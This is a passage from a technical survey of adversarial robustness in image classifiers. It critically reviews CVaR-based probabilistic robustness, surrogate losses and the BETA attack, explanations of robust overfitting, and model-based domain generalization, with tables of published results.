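| DALE | 84.8% | 50.0% | 82.9% |
| CVaR | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

CVaR training lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 10 points for PGD training. Robey and colleagues reported that CVaR training led every alternative by more than six points at 1% tolerance, but its lead over DALE was 5.7 points. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it led the best alternative by 1.8 points. On MNIST it led PGD training by only 0.2 points, and PGD training kept 94.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 26.0% for CVaR training.

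Under the PGD attack on CIFAR-10, the CVaR network classified 71 of the 10,000 test images correctly, fewer than the ordinary network did. It would therefore be no safer than the ordinary network against an attacker with access to gradients.

A short calculation shows how little protection a tolerance guarantees. Suppose that at most a share ρ of the perturbations of x cause an error, and that the same is true of another input x′ from a different class. Every point where their two perturbation cubes overlap is an error for at least one of them, so the overlap can fill at most a share 2ρ of a cube. If x′ differs from x by φ in every coordinate, the overlap is (1 − φ/2ε)^d, so φ must be at least 2ε(1 − (2ρ)^(1/d)). *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) places the nearest adversarial example halfway between the two inputs. An optimal classifier is then sure to resist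 every perturbation only up to a size of

ε(1 − (2ρ)^(1/d))

For ρ = 1% and d = 3,072, the guaranteed radius is 0.0013ε, or about a hundredth of a colour level when ε is 8 levels.

### What 100 draws can show

The test used 100 random perturbations per image, so an image passed at 1% tolerance if the network got at most one of them wrong. The result is weak evidence about any single image. Even if all 100 predictions are right, the true share of harmful perturbations could be as high as 3.0% at 95% confidence. With one error, it could be as high as 4.7%. An image with a true share of 3% has a 19% chance of passing, and an image with a true share of 0.5% has a 9% chance of failing. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is below 1% takes 299 random perturbations without an error.

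These mistakes partly cancel out over 10,000 images, and every method was tested the same way, so the ranking can still be right. But the scores don't certify individual images, and 100 draws give almost no information about tolerances such as one in a million.

### A misclassified point that costs nothing

The probabilistic loss depends only on s, the share of perturbations that the classifier gets wrong. A single input has no volume, so a classifier can get the unperturbed input x wrong and still have zero loss.

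Bungert and colleagues used two data points to show that a classifier can have zero probabilistic risk and still misclassify clean data. Suppose a point of class 0 is at (0, 0), a point of class 1 is at (4, 0), and perturbations have size at most ε = 1. A classifier that switches from class 0 to class 1 halfway between the points classifies both of them and all their perturbations correctly. If its prediction changes only at (0, 0), the clean error rises to 50%, but a random perturbation has zero probability of landing on that point, so the probabilistic risk remains 0 for every tolerance ρ, including ρ = 0. If ρ is positive, the misclassified region can also be a thin spike that reaches the point and fills less than a fraction ρ of the ball around it.

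The example works only when the data are concentrated at isolated points. If the data had a density that barely changed over a distance ε, the clean error would be close to the average of s, so a classifier with s ≤ ρ everywhere would misclassify at most about a fraction ρ of inputs. But a finite training set does consist of isolated points, so the training objective doesn't rule out such errors.

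This problem doesn't arise for linear classifiers when ρ is below 1/2 and the noise is symmetric. If a linear classifier gets x wrong and x + δ right, it must get x − δ wrong, because x lies midway between those two points and the boundary is flat. At least half of all perturbations therefore cause errors, so s exceeds ρ and x counts as a failure. The theorem about Gaussian classes covers only linear classifiers, so this objection doesn't affect it.

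Robey and colleagues presented ρ as a way to move gradually from adversarial training to ordinary training, but this fails at both ends of the range. In the two-point example, the altered classifier is an optimal solution at ρ = 0, but its adversarial risk is 50% while the original classifier's is 0. As ρ grows beyond 1, the 0-1 version of CVaR, s/ρ capped at 1, shrinks towards zero for every classifier, and it does not become the standard risk at any value of ρ.

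### A penalty on the length of the boundary

Bungert and colleagues repaired the definition by counting an input as a failure if the classifier gets the input itself wrong or gets more than a share ρ of its perturbations wrong. The repaired risk is

P[h(x) ≠ y] + P[h(x) = y and s > ρ]

This has the same form as the decomposition behind TRADES, which is natural error plus boundary error. Only correctly classified inputs near the decision boundary contribute to the second term, so a longer boundary tends to increase it. Bungert and colleagues proved that, for a smooth boundary and small ε, the second term is approximately ε times the length of the boundary, weighted more heavily where data is dense.

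For uniform noise in an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, the weight on the boundary penalty includes the factor v_ρ/ε, where v_ρ is the distance from the boundary at which a fraction ρ of perturbations cross it. The factor is 1 for adversarial training and 0 for ρ ≥ 1/2. In 3,072 dimensions with ρ = 1%, it is 0.042, so the penalty is about 24 times weaker than in adversarial training.

With the capped ratio in place of the threshold, the repaired risk does approach the standard risk as ρ grows. As ρ falls to 0, its lowest value approaches the lowest adversarial risk, but the classifiers that reach it can still differ from adversarially robust ones. Suppose that ε = 1, that points of class 0 at 0 and 0.8 have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and that a point of class 1 at 2.5 has the remaining 40%. The perturbations of 0.8 and 2.5 overlap, so a classifier can't be robust at both points, and it minimizes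 the risk by giving up robustness at 0.8. The repaired risk is 20% even if the classifier also assigns the exact point 0.8 to class 1. But an attacker can then move the input at 0 to 0.8, which raises the adversarial risk to 60%. Bungert and colleagues showed that noise that sometimes lands on other data points removes this discrepancy.

They also proved that, with the capped ratio, a best classifier exists for both the original and the repaired risk. With the threshold, they proved this only for soft classifiers, whose outputs can be any number between 0 and 1.

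For example, suppose two points of different classes have overlapping perturbation balls, and ρ is slightly smaller than the overlap's share of a ball. Assigning the whole overlap to one class makes the other point fail. Dividing the overlap into stripes, half for each class, gives zero loss, however fine the stripes are. But as the stripes get finer, the classifiers converge to an output of 0.5 throughout the overlap, and rounding that output assigns all of it to one class. The available proof relies on such limits, so the existence of a minimizer remains unproved for hard classifiers with a threshold.

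### The repair in practice

To train with the repaired loss, Bungert and colleagues compared the estimated CVaR of each image with its clean loss and lowered the larger of the two. They reran the original method with the same settings and averaged three runs on CIFAR-10:

| ρ in training | Clean, original | Clean, repaired | 1% tolerance, original | 1% tolerance, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.7% | 80.7% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
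| 0.1 | 88.3% | 88.2% | 78.3% | 78.8% |
| 0.3 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| 0.5 | 90.7% | 91.5% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The repair made little difference. Lowering ρ also didn't make the networks behave more like adversarially trained ones. At ρ = 0.01, their clean accuracy was about ten points lower than at ρ = 0.5, and their accuracy under PGD was below 0.3%. The repaired method at ρ = 0.3 had the highest accuracy under PGD, at 11.8%.

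No run came close to the 88.6% that Robey and colleagues reported at 1% tolerance. They didn't report which training ρ they used for the table, and some of the values they tried were above 1, where the algorithm amounts to training on random noise. CVaR may therefore account for little of the published lead.

Bungert and colleagues then drew 100 perturbations of every misclassified CIFAR-10 image to look for images whose perturbations the network mostly gets right. For the vast majority, the network got all 100 wrong, but for a few it got most of them right. The repaired method didn't clearly reduce the number of such images. They attributed this to the small samples used to estimate CVaR. Their theorem ruling out such points also covers only exact minimizers at ρ = 0, while the networks were trained approximately, with ρ between 0.01 and 0.5.

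### Learning with a tolerance

The threshold at ρ also creates a problem for learning theory. Raman and colleagues proved that, for any sample size, there is a class of classifiers that no proper learner can reliably learn from that many examples. For each proper learner, there is a data distribution on which some classifier in the class has zero risk, but the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of returning a classifier with risk above 1/8.

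Robey and colleagues state in their introduction that probabilistically robust learning has the same sample complexity as ordinary learning, but their proposition proves this only for one specially built class. A tolerance makes some classes easier to learn than they are under worst-case robustness, but no proper learner can learn certain others even with the tolerance. The two results are compatible because they concern different classes.

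The cause is the jump in the loss. When s equals ρ, enlarging the error region by any amount changes the loss from 0 to 1, so nearly identical classifiers can have very different losses. The capped ratio has no jump, because its slope in s is at most 1/ρ. Raman and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows with the square of the slope, so at ρ = 1% it is 10,000 times the bound for the average error, apart from logarithmic factors.

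A similar ramp explains why learning becomes possible when the learner trains at a tolerance of 1% and is judged at 2%. The ramp is a loss that rises from 0 at s = 1% to 1 at s = 2%, so it is never above the training loss or below the loss used for judging. If the training loss is low on the sample, the ramp loss is low there too. Because the ramp has no jump, its true average is also low with enough data, and so is the true average of the loss at 2%.

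This argument also works with worst-case loss in place of the training loss. Raman and colleagues proved that minimizing worst-case loss on a large enough sample gives a classifier whose probabilistic risk is at most slightly above the lowest adversarial risk in the class. This holds for any noise distribution over Δ, and the number of samples needed grows as 1/ρ². In theory, adversarial training therefore also protects against random noise if some classifier in the class has a low adversarial risk.

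### The PRBench comparison

*PRBench* compares 13 training methods using 229 networks and seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training gave better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it, but those methods kept higher clean accuracy. The table shows results for some of the benchmark's 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10. The robustness scores count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, so multiplying a score by clean accuracy converts it to a share of all test images.

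| Training method | Clean accuracy | 1% tolerance, correct images | 1% tolerance, all images | AutoAttack | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 0.0% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 0.0% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 46.3% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 98.1% | 85.9% | 44.8% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 44.0% | 160 |

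Among correctly classified images, PGD training beats CVaR training by 5.4 points, whereas Robey and colleagues found CVaR training 6.2 points ahead. Most of this difference comes from which images are counted. Over all images, the PGD network scores 82.2%, almost the same as the 82.3% reported in 2022, and falls slightly behind CVaR.

*PRBench* describes the 2022 code's inclusion of misclassified images as a potential inconsistency, on the grounds that a consistently wrong network isn't robust. But the 2022 measure compares every prediction with the true label, so consistently wrong predictions already count as failures. Leaving out misclassified images favors networks that classify only easy images correctly. The score over all images is more informative for someone who has to use the network on every image.

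The CVaR network also did worse in *PRBench*, scoring 83.2% over all images instead of 88.6%. Its clean accuracy is close to what Bungert and colleagues got with ρ = 0.3, so a smaller training ρ may be the reason. Noise training did much better than in 2022, when it had barely differed from ordinary training. It matched CVaR's 2022 result in about a twentieth of the time CVaR training took in *PRBench*. CVaR training took twice as long as PGD training, although Robey and colleagues had described it as requiring considerably less computation.

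The CVaR network also shows why a PGD test alone can mislead. Its accuracy was 41.8% under 10 PGD steps and 33.5% under 20, but zero under AutoAttack.

Adversarial training has a clearer advantage when the noise is stronger than expected. At a radius of 0.12, nearly four times the training radius, the PGD network correctly classified 94.9% of perturbations of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 70.5% for the network trained on uniform noise. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives 79.5% and 66.4%. Training on Gaussian noise raised the second figure to 79.6%, so much of the gap depends on the noise used in training. When the test noise was also Gaussian, PGD training was ahead again, with 76.7% compared with 65.8%.

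The dedicated methods usually generalized better. For CVaR, the average share of harmless perturbations was 3.9 points lower on test images than on training images. The gap was 4.8 points for uniform noise and 11.4 for PGD. *PRBench* attributes the better generalization to smoothness, and states that if the ordinary loss is smooth in the network's weights, the CVaR objective is smooth too. This is false in general. One counterexample is the loss 1 + θu, where θ is a weight between −1 and 1 and the noise u is uniform between −1 and 1. For each u the loss is a straight line in θ, but its CVaR is 1 + (1 − ρ)|θ|, which has a kink at θ = 0 for every ρ below 1. The measured differences don't depend on this argument, but they still need an explanation.

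### Hybrid training

AT-PR, a method from 2025, uses attacks to improve probabilistic robustness. It runs PGD from several starting points and explores the decision boundary around the adversarial examples it finds. It then trains on the example surrounded by the largest region in which every point is adversarial. This aims to shrink that region, whereas ordinary adversarial training targets the highest loss.

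In *PRBench*, AT-PR had 2.5 points more clean accuracy than PGD training and 2.3 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. It took more than five times as long, and its generalization gap was just as large. *PRBench* also introduced KL-PGD to separate the effects of two loss functions. KL-PGD searches for perturbations with the KL divergence, as TRADES does, but trains on them with cross-entropy. It had higher accuracy than AT-PR both on clean images and under AutoAttack, and took a sixth of the time. In probabilistic robustness at 1% tolerance, measured on correctly classified images, it trailed AT-PR by 0.1 points.

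Based on these results, *PRBench* cautiously suggests that there may be little practical need for separate methods to train for probabilistic robustness. That is reasonable if the noise may be stronger than expected or an attacker may be present. If the noise is known and there is no attacker, the CIFAR-10 results favor training on that noise, which gave the highest score over all images and took no longer than ordinary training.

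Work on dedicated methods has continued with *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, which proves that the average share of harmless perturbations is at least 1 minus the product of a risk averaged over the data and a factor that depends on the network's weights. Lowering the risk therefore improves the guarantee only if the factor doesn't grow enough to cancel the reduction.

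## The surrogate-loss critique and adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game

After their work on probabilistic robustness, which changed the goal of training, Robey, Pappas and Hassani returned to the worst-case goal and questioned the loss used to pursue it. The goal is to prevent classification errors, but the 0-1 error is a step function with no useful gradient. Adversarial training therefore uses a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, both to find perturbations and to update the weights. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey et al., 2023) argues that this substitution is sound for the defender, who updates the weights, but not for the attacker, who finds the perturbations.

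### How an upper bound misleads an attacker

A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the 0-1 error. A defender who makes the average cross-entropy small therefore also makes errors rare.

An attacker wants to raise the error, and a high upper bound on the error doesn't show that the error itself is high. In an example from Robey and colleagues, a network chooses among ten classes, and two perturbations lead to different outputs. The first gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still right, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. The second gives the true class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy therefore picks the first perturbation and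 misses the one that causes an error.

Croce and Hein had fixed a different problem in PGD, in which vanishing gradients stop the search too early. In this example the attacker fails even after finding the true maximum.

An appendix shows the same failure in an actual classifier. It is linear, with two inputs and three classes, whose raw scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At x = (0, −1) the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move x by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.8:

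| Perturbation | Scores | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Right |
| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Wrong |

The first perturbation maximizes the cross-entropy. To see why it wins, let m_j be the raw score of wrong class j minus the score of the true class. Cross-entropy equals

ln(1 + Σ_{j≠y} e^{m_j})

The sum covers all the wrong classes, so bringing both close to the true class can raise it more than pushing one past the true class.

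### When the attacker can be misled

Robey and colleagues wrote that the largest cross-entropy can be arbitrarily high without any error, but this requires the number of classes to grow without limit. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above ln 10, or about 2.30, means that the true class has a probability below 0.1. The other nine classes then share a probability of more than 0.9, so at least one of them has more than 0.1 and the prediction is wrong.

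If the highest cross-entropy within Δ is below 0.69, therefore, no perturbation causes an error. If it is above 2.30, the perturbation that reaches it causes an error. The attacker can miss an existing error only if the maximum lies between these values. The upper limit rises to 4.61 for 100 classes and 6.91 for 1,000. For two classes, both limits are ln 2, so the attacker can't miss an existing error. This also follows from the formula above, because with a single wrong class cross-entropy always rises with m_j, so maximizing one maximizes the other.

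### Two objectives

The proposed remedy is to let the attacker maximize the lead of a wrong class directly. A perturbation causes an error exactly when some m_j is positive, ignoring ties. If the largest m_j over all wrong classes and all of Δ is positive, the perturbation that reaches it is an adversarial example. If it is negative, no adversarial example exists. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy, which gives the problem

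min_θ E[ ℓ(f_θ(x + δ*), y) ], where δ* maximizes max_{j≠y} m_j(δ) over δ in Δ

This is a bilevel program, an optimization problem that contains the solution of another. Standard adversarial training is a zero-sum game because the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. Here the attacker and defender have different objectives, so the game is not zero-sum. DALE had already allowed different losses for the attack and the training, but without this argument for choosing them.

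Robey and colleagues also claimed that training on perturbations that maximize cross-entropy guarantees no improvement in robustness. This claim is too strong if the attack finds the true maximum. Any perturbation that causes an error has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2 (about 0.69), so the adversarial risk divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the robust error. The new objective divided by ln 2 is also an upper bound, and it is at least as tight, because the cross-entropy at δ* can't exceed the maximum. In practice, neither bound is guaranteed. A deep network's cross-entropy and leads m_j both have many separate peaks, so neither attack is sure to find its maximum.

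### Surrogates that fail the defender

An upper bound helps most when training can bring it close to zero. If some error is unavoidable, the network with the lowest surrogate loss might not have the lowest error. A surrogate is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of functions that minimizes the surrogate risk in the limit also minimizes the classification error in the limit. In ordinary two-class problems, a convex loss is consistent if it slopes downward where the two classes' scores tie. In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved that no convex surrogate is consistent under adversarial attack.

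Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) gave a counterexample in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. Both classes are equally common and spread evenly over the same small ball, and the attacker can move any point in the ball to any other. The best possible robust error is 50%, which a classifier achieves by always guessing the same class. If a network's score is 0.01 at the centre of the ball and −0.01 everywhere else, and the sign of the score decides the class, the attacker can always reach a point with the wrong sign, so the robust error is 100%. But the adversarial cross-entropy is 0.698, barely above its minimum of 0.693, and it approaches that minimum as the scores shrink toward zero.

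This example has two classes, so the formulation by Robey and colleagues coincides with standard adversarial training and fails in the same way. Separate objectives correct the attacker's choice of perturbation, but they don't make cross-entropy consistent for the defender.

Frank and Niles-Weed also found the exact condition for consistency. If φ(α) is the loss when the true class leads by α, the surrogate is consistent under attack exactly when some α satisfies

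(φ(α) + φ(−α))/2 < φ(0)

A convex loss can't satisfy this, because the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is never below φ(0). One loss that does is 1 when α is negative, falls steadily from 1 at α = 0 to 0 at α = 1, and stays there. The average of φ(1) and φ(−1) is then 0.5, which is below φ(0) = 1. However, this loss is flat for misclassified points, so gradient descent can't learn from them.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for learners limited to a restricted set of functions, as with a fixed network architecture. It shows that, under mild assumptions, convex losses have no useful bounds of this kind in the adversarial setting.

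These failures may be rare. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, called the known counterexample atypical and proved the first bounds on robust error for the convex losses common in adversarial training. For data with a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is also consistent under attack if, roughly, an optimal attack almost never produces inputs for which both classes are equally likely. In the counterexample, both classes are equally likely for every input. If some classifier has zero robust error, as the measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest for photographs, lowering the adversarial cross-entropy to zero also lowers the robust error to zero.

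Robey and colleagues discussed this literature and left a consistency analysis of their own method to future work.

### The BETA attack

Their attack, the Best Targeted Attack (BETA), treats each wrong class separately:

1. Start one perturbation δ_j for each wrong class j.
2. Repeat T times: move each δ_j in a direction that raises m_j, then project it back onto Δ and the valid range of colour values.
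3. Return the δ_j with the largest m_j.

The amount of computation grows with the number of classes. Ten steps on a CIFAR-10 image take 90 gradient calculations, compared with 10 for PGD. With 1,000 classes, ten steps would take 9,990.

Robey and colleagues ran 30 steps of BETA on nine leading models from RobustBench. Robust accuracies were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, so on 10,000 test images BETA missed at most about 17 errors that AutoAttack found. BETA was also about five times as fast as AutoAttack on average. However, one of AutoAttack's components, a version of PGD that targets one wrong class at a time, did at least as well as BETA on all nine models with the same number of steps, lowering robust accuracy by up to 0.13 points more. The experiment supports attacking classes separately but shows no advantage for BETA over this existing method.

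*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) had already introduced this idea with MultiTargeted, an attack that maximizes the lead of each wrong class in turn. It lowered the accuracy of the network by Mądry and colleagues to 44.05% and that of the network by Zhang and colleagues to 53.07%, both within 0.01 percentage points of the figures that RobustBench lists.

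Gowal and colleagues explained why searching separately for each wrong class can find errors that a single search for the largest lead misses. Gradient ascent may start where one wrong class scores closest to the true class and raise that class's relative score until it reaches the edge of Δ, even when only a different class can overtake the true one. On random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two starting points found 96.16% of the errors, while MultiTargeted found all of them.

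Robey and colleagues replied that the earlier theorem covers only linear functions, while theirs holds for any network. But the two theorems establish different things. Gowal and colleagues proved that an algorithm finds the worst perturbation if the network is linear within Δ. Robey and colleagues proved that the perturbation that maximizes their objective is the right one to look for, and assumed that the attacker can find it.

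Finding it is still difficult for deep networks. On an MNIST network that was far from linear near the data, ordinary PGD lowered accuracy to 88.21%, while MultiTargeted lowered it only to 88.43% with the same amount of computation. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that a margin loss was the most reliable single choice on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching from cross-entropy to a margin loss within one run always gave a stronger attack than either loss alone.

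### Training with BETA

BETA adversarial training finds perturbations with BETA instead of PGD, then updates the network's weights using the cross-entropy at those perturbations. An appendix proposes a smoother version that trains on the perturbations for all the wrong classes, weighted by e^{μm_j}, where m_j is class j's lead over the true class and μ is a constant. Robey and colleagues justified this version as using a lower bound on the largest lead, but the expression they derived, (1/μ) ln Σ e^{μm_j}, is an upper bound. If nine wrong classes all trail the true class by 0.1 and μ = 1, this bound equals 2.10 even though there is no error. The perturbations are still sound because the algorithm maximizes each m_j separately.

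The main experiment concerned robust overfitting, the decline in robustness on test images as adversarial training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) had measured it on four datasets in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10, the test error under a PGD attack fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. It rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN, from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100, and from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet with ε = 4/255. The simplest remedy was early stopping, which keeps the best network from partway through training. With it, PGD training did as well as TRADES.

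Robey and colleagues compared the best and last checkpoints of 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used five attacks, including APGD, one of the self-tuning versions of PGD in AutoAttack. The last two columns give the lowest accuracy under any of the five.

| Training method | Clean, best | APGD, best | APGD, last | Lowest, best | Lowest, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 44.4% | 42.6% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
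| TRADES | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART | 78.8% | 45.0% | 42.9% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0% | 41.4% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

APGD understates the decline of the PGD-trained network. The last checkpoint has 42.6% accuracy under APGD but 39.5% under an ordinary 40-step PGD attack. The lowest accuracy under any attack is the most informative figure, and by that measure PGD training lost 4.2 points between its best and last checkpoints, while ten-step BETA training lost 0.2.

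With early stopping, BETA's advantage is much smaller. The ten-step version beat PGD training by 1.7 points on clean images and 0.7 under the strongest attack, but needed nine times as many gradient calculations to find perturbations. Robey and colleagues described the two methods as comparable in this case.

They also concluded that their formulation eliminates robust overfitting. That fairly describes these runs, although the 20-step network still lost 1.3 points under a ten-step PGD attack. One architecture, one dataset and one norm are too few to show that the method eliminates overfitting in general. Rice and colleagues measured their largest increase in error on ImageNet, where BETA training would also take the most compute because of the number of classes.

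### Other explanations of robust overfitting

Robey and colleagues attributed robust overfitting to the use of the wrong surrogate for the attacker. But Rice and colleagues found that the robust loss on test images also rises. The surrogate itself therefore fails to generalize, which a mismatch between the surrogate and the error doesn't explain. BETA's attacker also used more computation than PGD's, and the experiment included no PGD training with the same number of gradient calculations. BETA's benefit could therefore come from a stronger search instead of a better objective.

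Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, traced the overfitting to cuts in the learning rate. Their network began to overfit as soon as they cut the rate, no matter when they did so, and never overfit in a run without a cut. They argued that a lower learning rate lets the network memorize patterns in the training perturbations that don't help on new images. Rice and colleagues had found that smoother schedules still led to overfitting, which suggests that the timing of the cut is only part of the explanation.

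Their method, ReBAT, cuts the learning rate by a smaller factor and penalizes differences between the network's predictions and those of a running average of its past versions. It still uses cross-entropy to find perturbations. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and final checkpoints:

| Dataset and network | PGD training | ReBAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 47.51% → 42.31% | 51.13% → 51.22% |
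| CIFAR-10, wide, 34 layers | 51.94% → 45.87% | 54.78% → 54.80% |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 24.84% → 19.80% | 27.60% → 27.29% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 18 layers | 17.29% → 14.19% | 20.54% → 19.79% |

ReBAT nearly removed overfitting on three datasets and two architectures, so replacing the attacker's cross-entropy is not necessary to achieve this. Wang and colleagues also reduced overfitting by strengthening the training attack, with a larger ε and more steps, after cutting the learning rate. This makes the missing comparison at equal computation more important.

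Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied learned features that belong to more than one class, such as wheels. Wheels help separate cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the score for trucks when the image shows a car. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on shared features, which hurts robustness on new images. In one run of 200 passes through the training data, the network relied on shared features most around pass 108, when it was most robust, and much less by the end. Training with softer labels, which give some probability to similar classes, preserved the shared features and reduced overfitting.

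In this account, overfitting comes from the loss that the defender minimizes, which BETA training leaves unchanged. The account therefore doesn't explain why BETA training avoided overfitting, unless the stronger attack also kept the network from discarding shared features.

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) offers some support for judging perturbations by the margin. In an 18-layer network trained with PGD, attacks on images changed the raw scores less, on average, when they succeeded than when they failed. A large change in the output is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack causes an error.

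### Later bilevel methods

Later researchers adopted the bilevel form more readily than the margin objective. *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2025) notes that a bilevel problem reduces to the standard min-max problem when the attacker maximizes the defender's own loss. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) reports that, with 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, bilevel methods generally did better than standard adversarial training and TRADES. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (November 2026) still had the attacker maximize cross-entropy.

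BETA training holds the perturbation fixed while it updates the weights. In a min-max problem, this gives the right gradient if the attacker has found a unique maximum. When the two players have different objectives, the gradient generally needs another term, which BETA omits, for how the attacker's perturbation changes with the weights. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* estimates this term by comparing the perturbations that the attack returns for slightly different weights.

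Safety training for language models raises the same choice between one objective and two. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a zero-sum game, while *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that the attacker's and defender's goals are not exact opposites.

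## Constraints and quantiles applied to changes of environment

The methods so far protect against small changes to single inputs. Many real failures come instead from a change of environment, such as a new hospital whose tissue slides differ in colour from those in the training data. Domain generalization is the problem of training on data from some environments, such as hospitals, cameras or sites, and predicting well in environments absent from that data. Robey's thesis covers the group's work on this problem between its chapters on perturbations and those on jailbreaks.

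### Learned changes in place of added noise

Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes every pixel value by more than six times the usual ε of 8/255. Enlarging the perturbation balls to include this change would not work, because the balls around some images of different classes would overlap. However, the change in brightness can be described by a single number.

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, therefore replaced x + δ with G(x, δ), a function that changes the weather, lighting or another condition in an image:

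min_θ E[ max_{δ∈Δ} ℓ(f_θ(G(x, δ)), y) ]

Setting G(x, δ) = x + δ gives ordinary adversarial training. For rotations, G has a known formula and δ is the angle. No formula adds snow to a photograph, so they trained an image-translation network, MUNIT, on unlabelled images from two conditions, such as clear and snowy streets. MUNIT separates an image's content from a code for its condition, so a new code produces a new version of the same scene. Each code had eight numbers, which made Δ far smaller than a ball in 3,072 dimensions.

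They tried three ways to choose δ during training. MAT takes gradient steps that raise the loss, MDA adds several random draws to the training data, and MRT uses the worst of several random draws. As published, MRT picks the draw with the highest total loss over a whole batch. If losses vary independently, the highest average loss among ten draws for a batch of 64 images is only about 0.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 if MRT chose separately for each image. MRT should therefore behave much like MDA, and in seven tests on traffic signs and house numbers their accuracies differed by at most 2.5 points. MAT's accuracy ranged from 19 points below MRT's to 14 points above. Random draws are useful here because Δ has few dimensions and the weather isn't chosen to fool the classifier, but they are useless against an attacker who can change individual pixels.

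The most demanding test used CURE-TSR, a dataset of traffic signs with conditions graded from 0 (none) to 5 (most severe). MUNIT learned from unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, and the MRT classifier trained on labelled images at level 0. The competing methods also got the labels for level 2. Accuracy at level 5 was:

| Condition | Ordinary training | PGD training | MRT, 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
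| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Lost colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

Robustness to small perturbations did not carry over reliably, since PGD training was worse than ordinary training in two of the four conditions.

A second experiment, on 50 ImageNet classes with artificial corruptions, is harder to interpret. MDA raised accuracy on bright images from 26.9% to 53.0%. AugMix, a method that mixes standard image changes, scored 0.6% on the same images and about 1% on snow and contrast. Random guessing among 50 classes would give 2%, so the AugMix baseline probably malfunctioned. On fog, where it worked, AugMix scored 29.1% and MDA 24.6%.

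### Invariance as a constraint

Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, moved the maximum outside the average:

min_θ max_e E[ ℓ(f_θ(G(x, e)), y) ]

Here e is an environment, which affects all its images together. Suppose one image has a loss of 1 in snow and 0 in fog, and another has the reverse. Choosing the worst environment for each image separately gives an average loss of 1, but the average in either environment is 0.5.

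They assumed that environments differ only through G, and that G doesn't change the relation between image and label. For example, a hospital's stain alters the colours of a slide but not whether the cells are cancerous. The assumption fails if the change hides the evidence, as thick fog can hide a sign, or if the label influences the appearance.

Under this assumption, the best classifier makes the same prediction for x and G(x, e). Its risk is then equal in all environments, and the maximum disappears. After a small relaxation, the problem becomes

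min_θ E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ] subject to E[ D(f_θ(x), f_θ(G(x, e))) ] ≤ γ for every e

where D is the KL divergence and γ is a small margin. The Lagrangian resembles the TRADES loss, except that G supplies the changes and primal-dual training adjusts the weight on D. DALE has the opposite arrangement, with the clean loss in the constraint.

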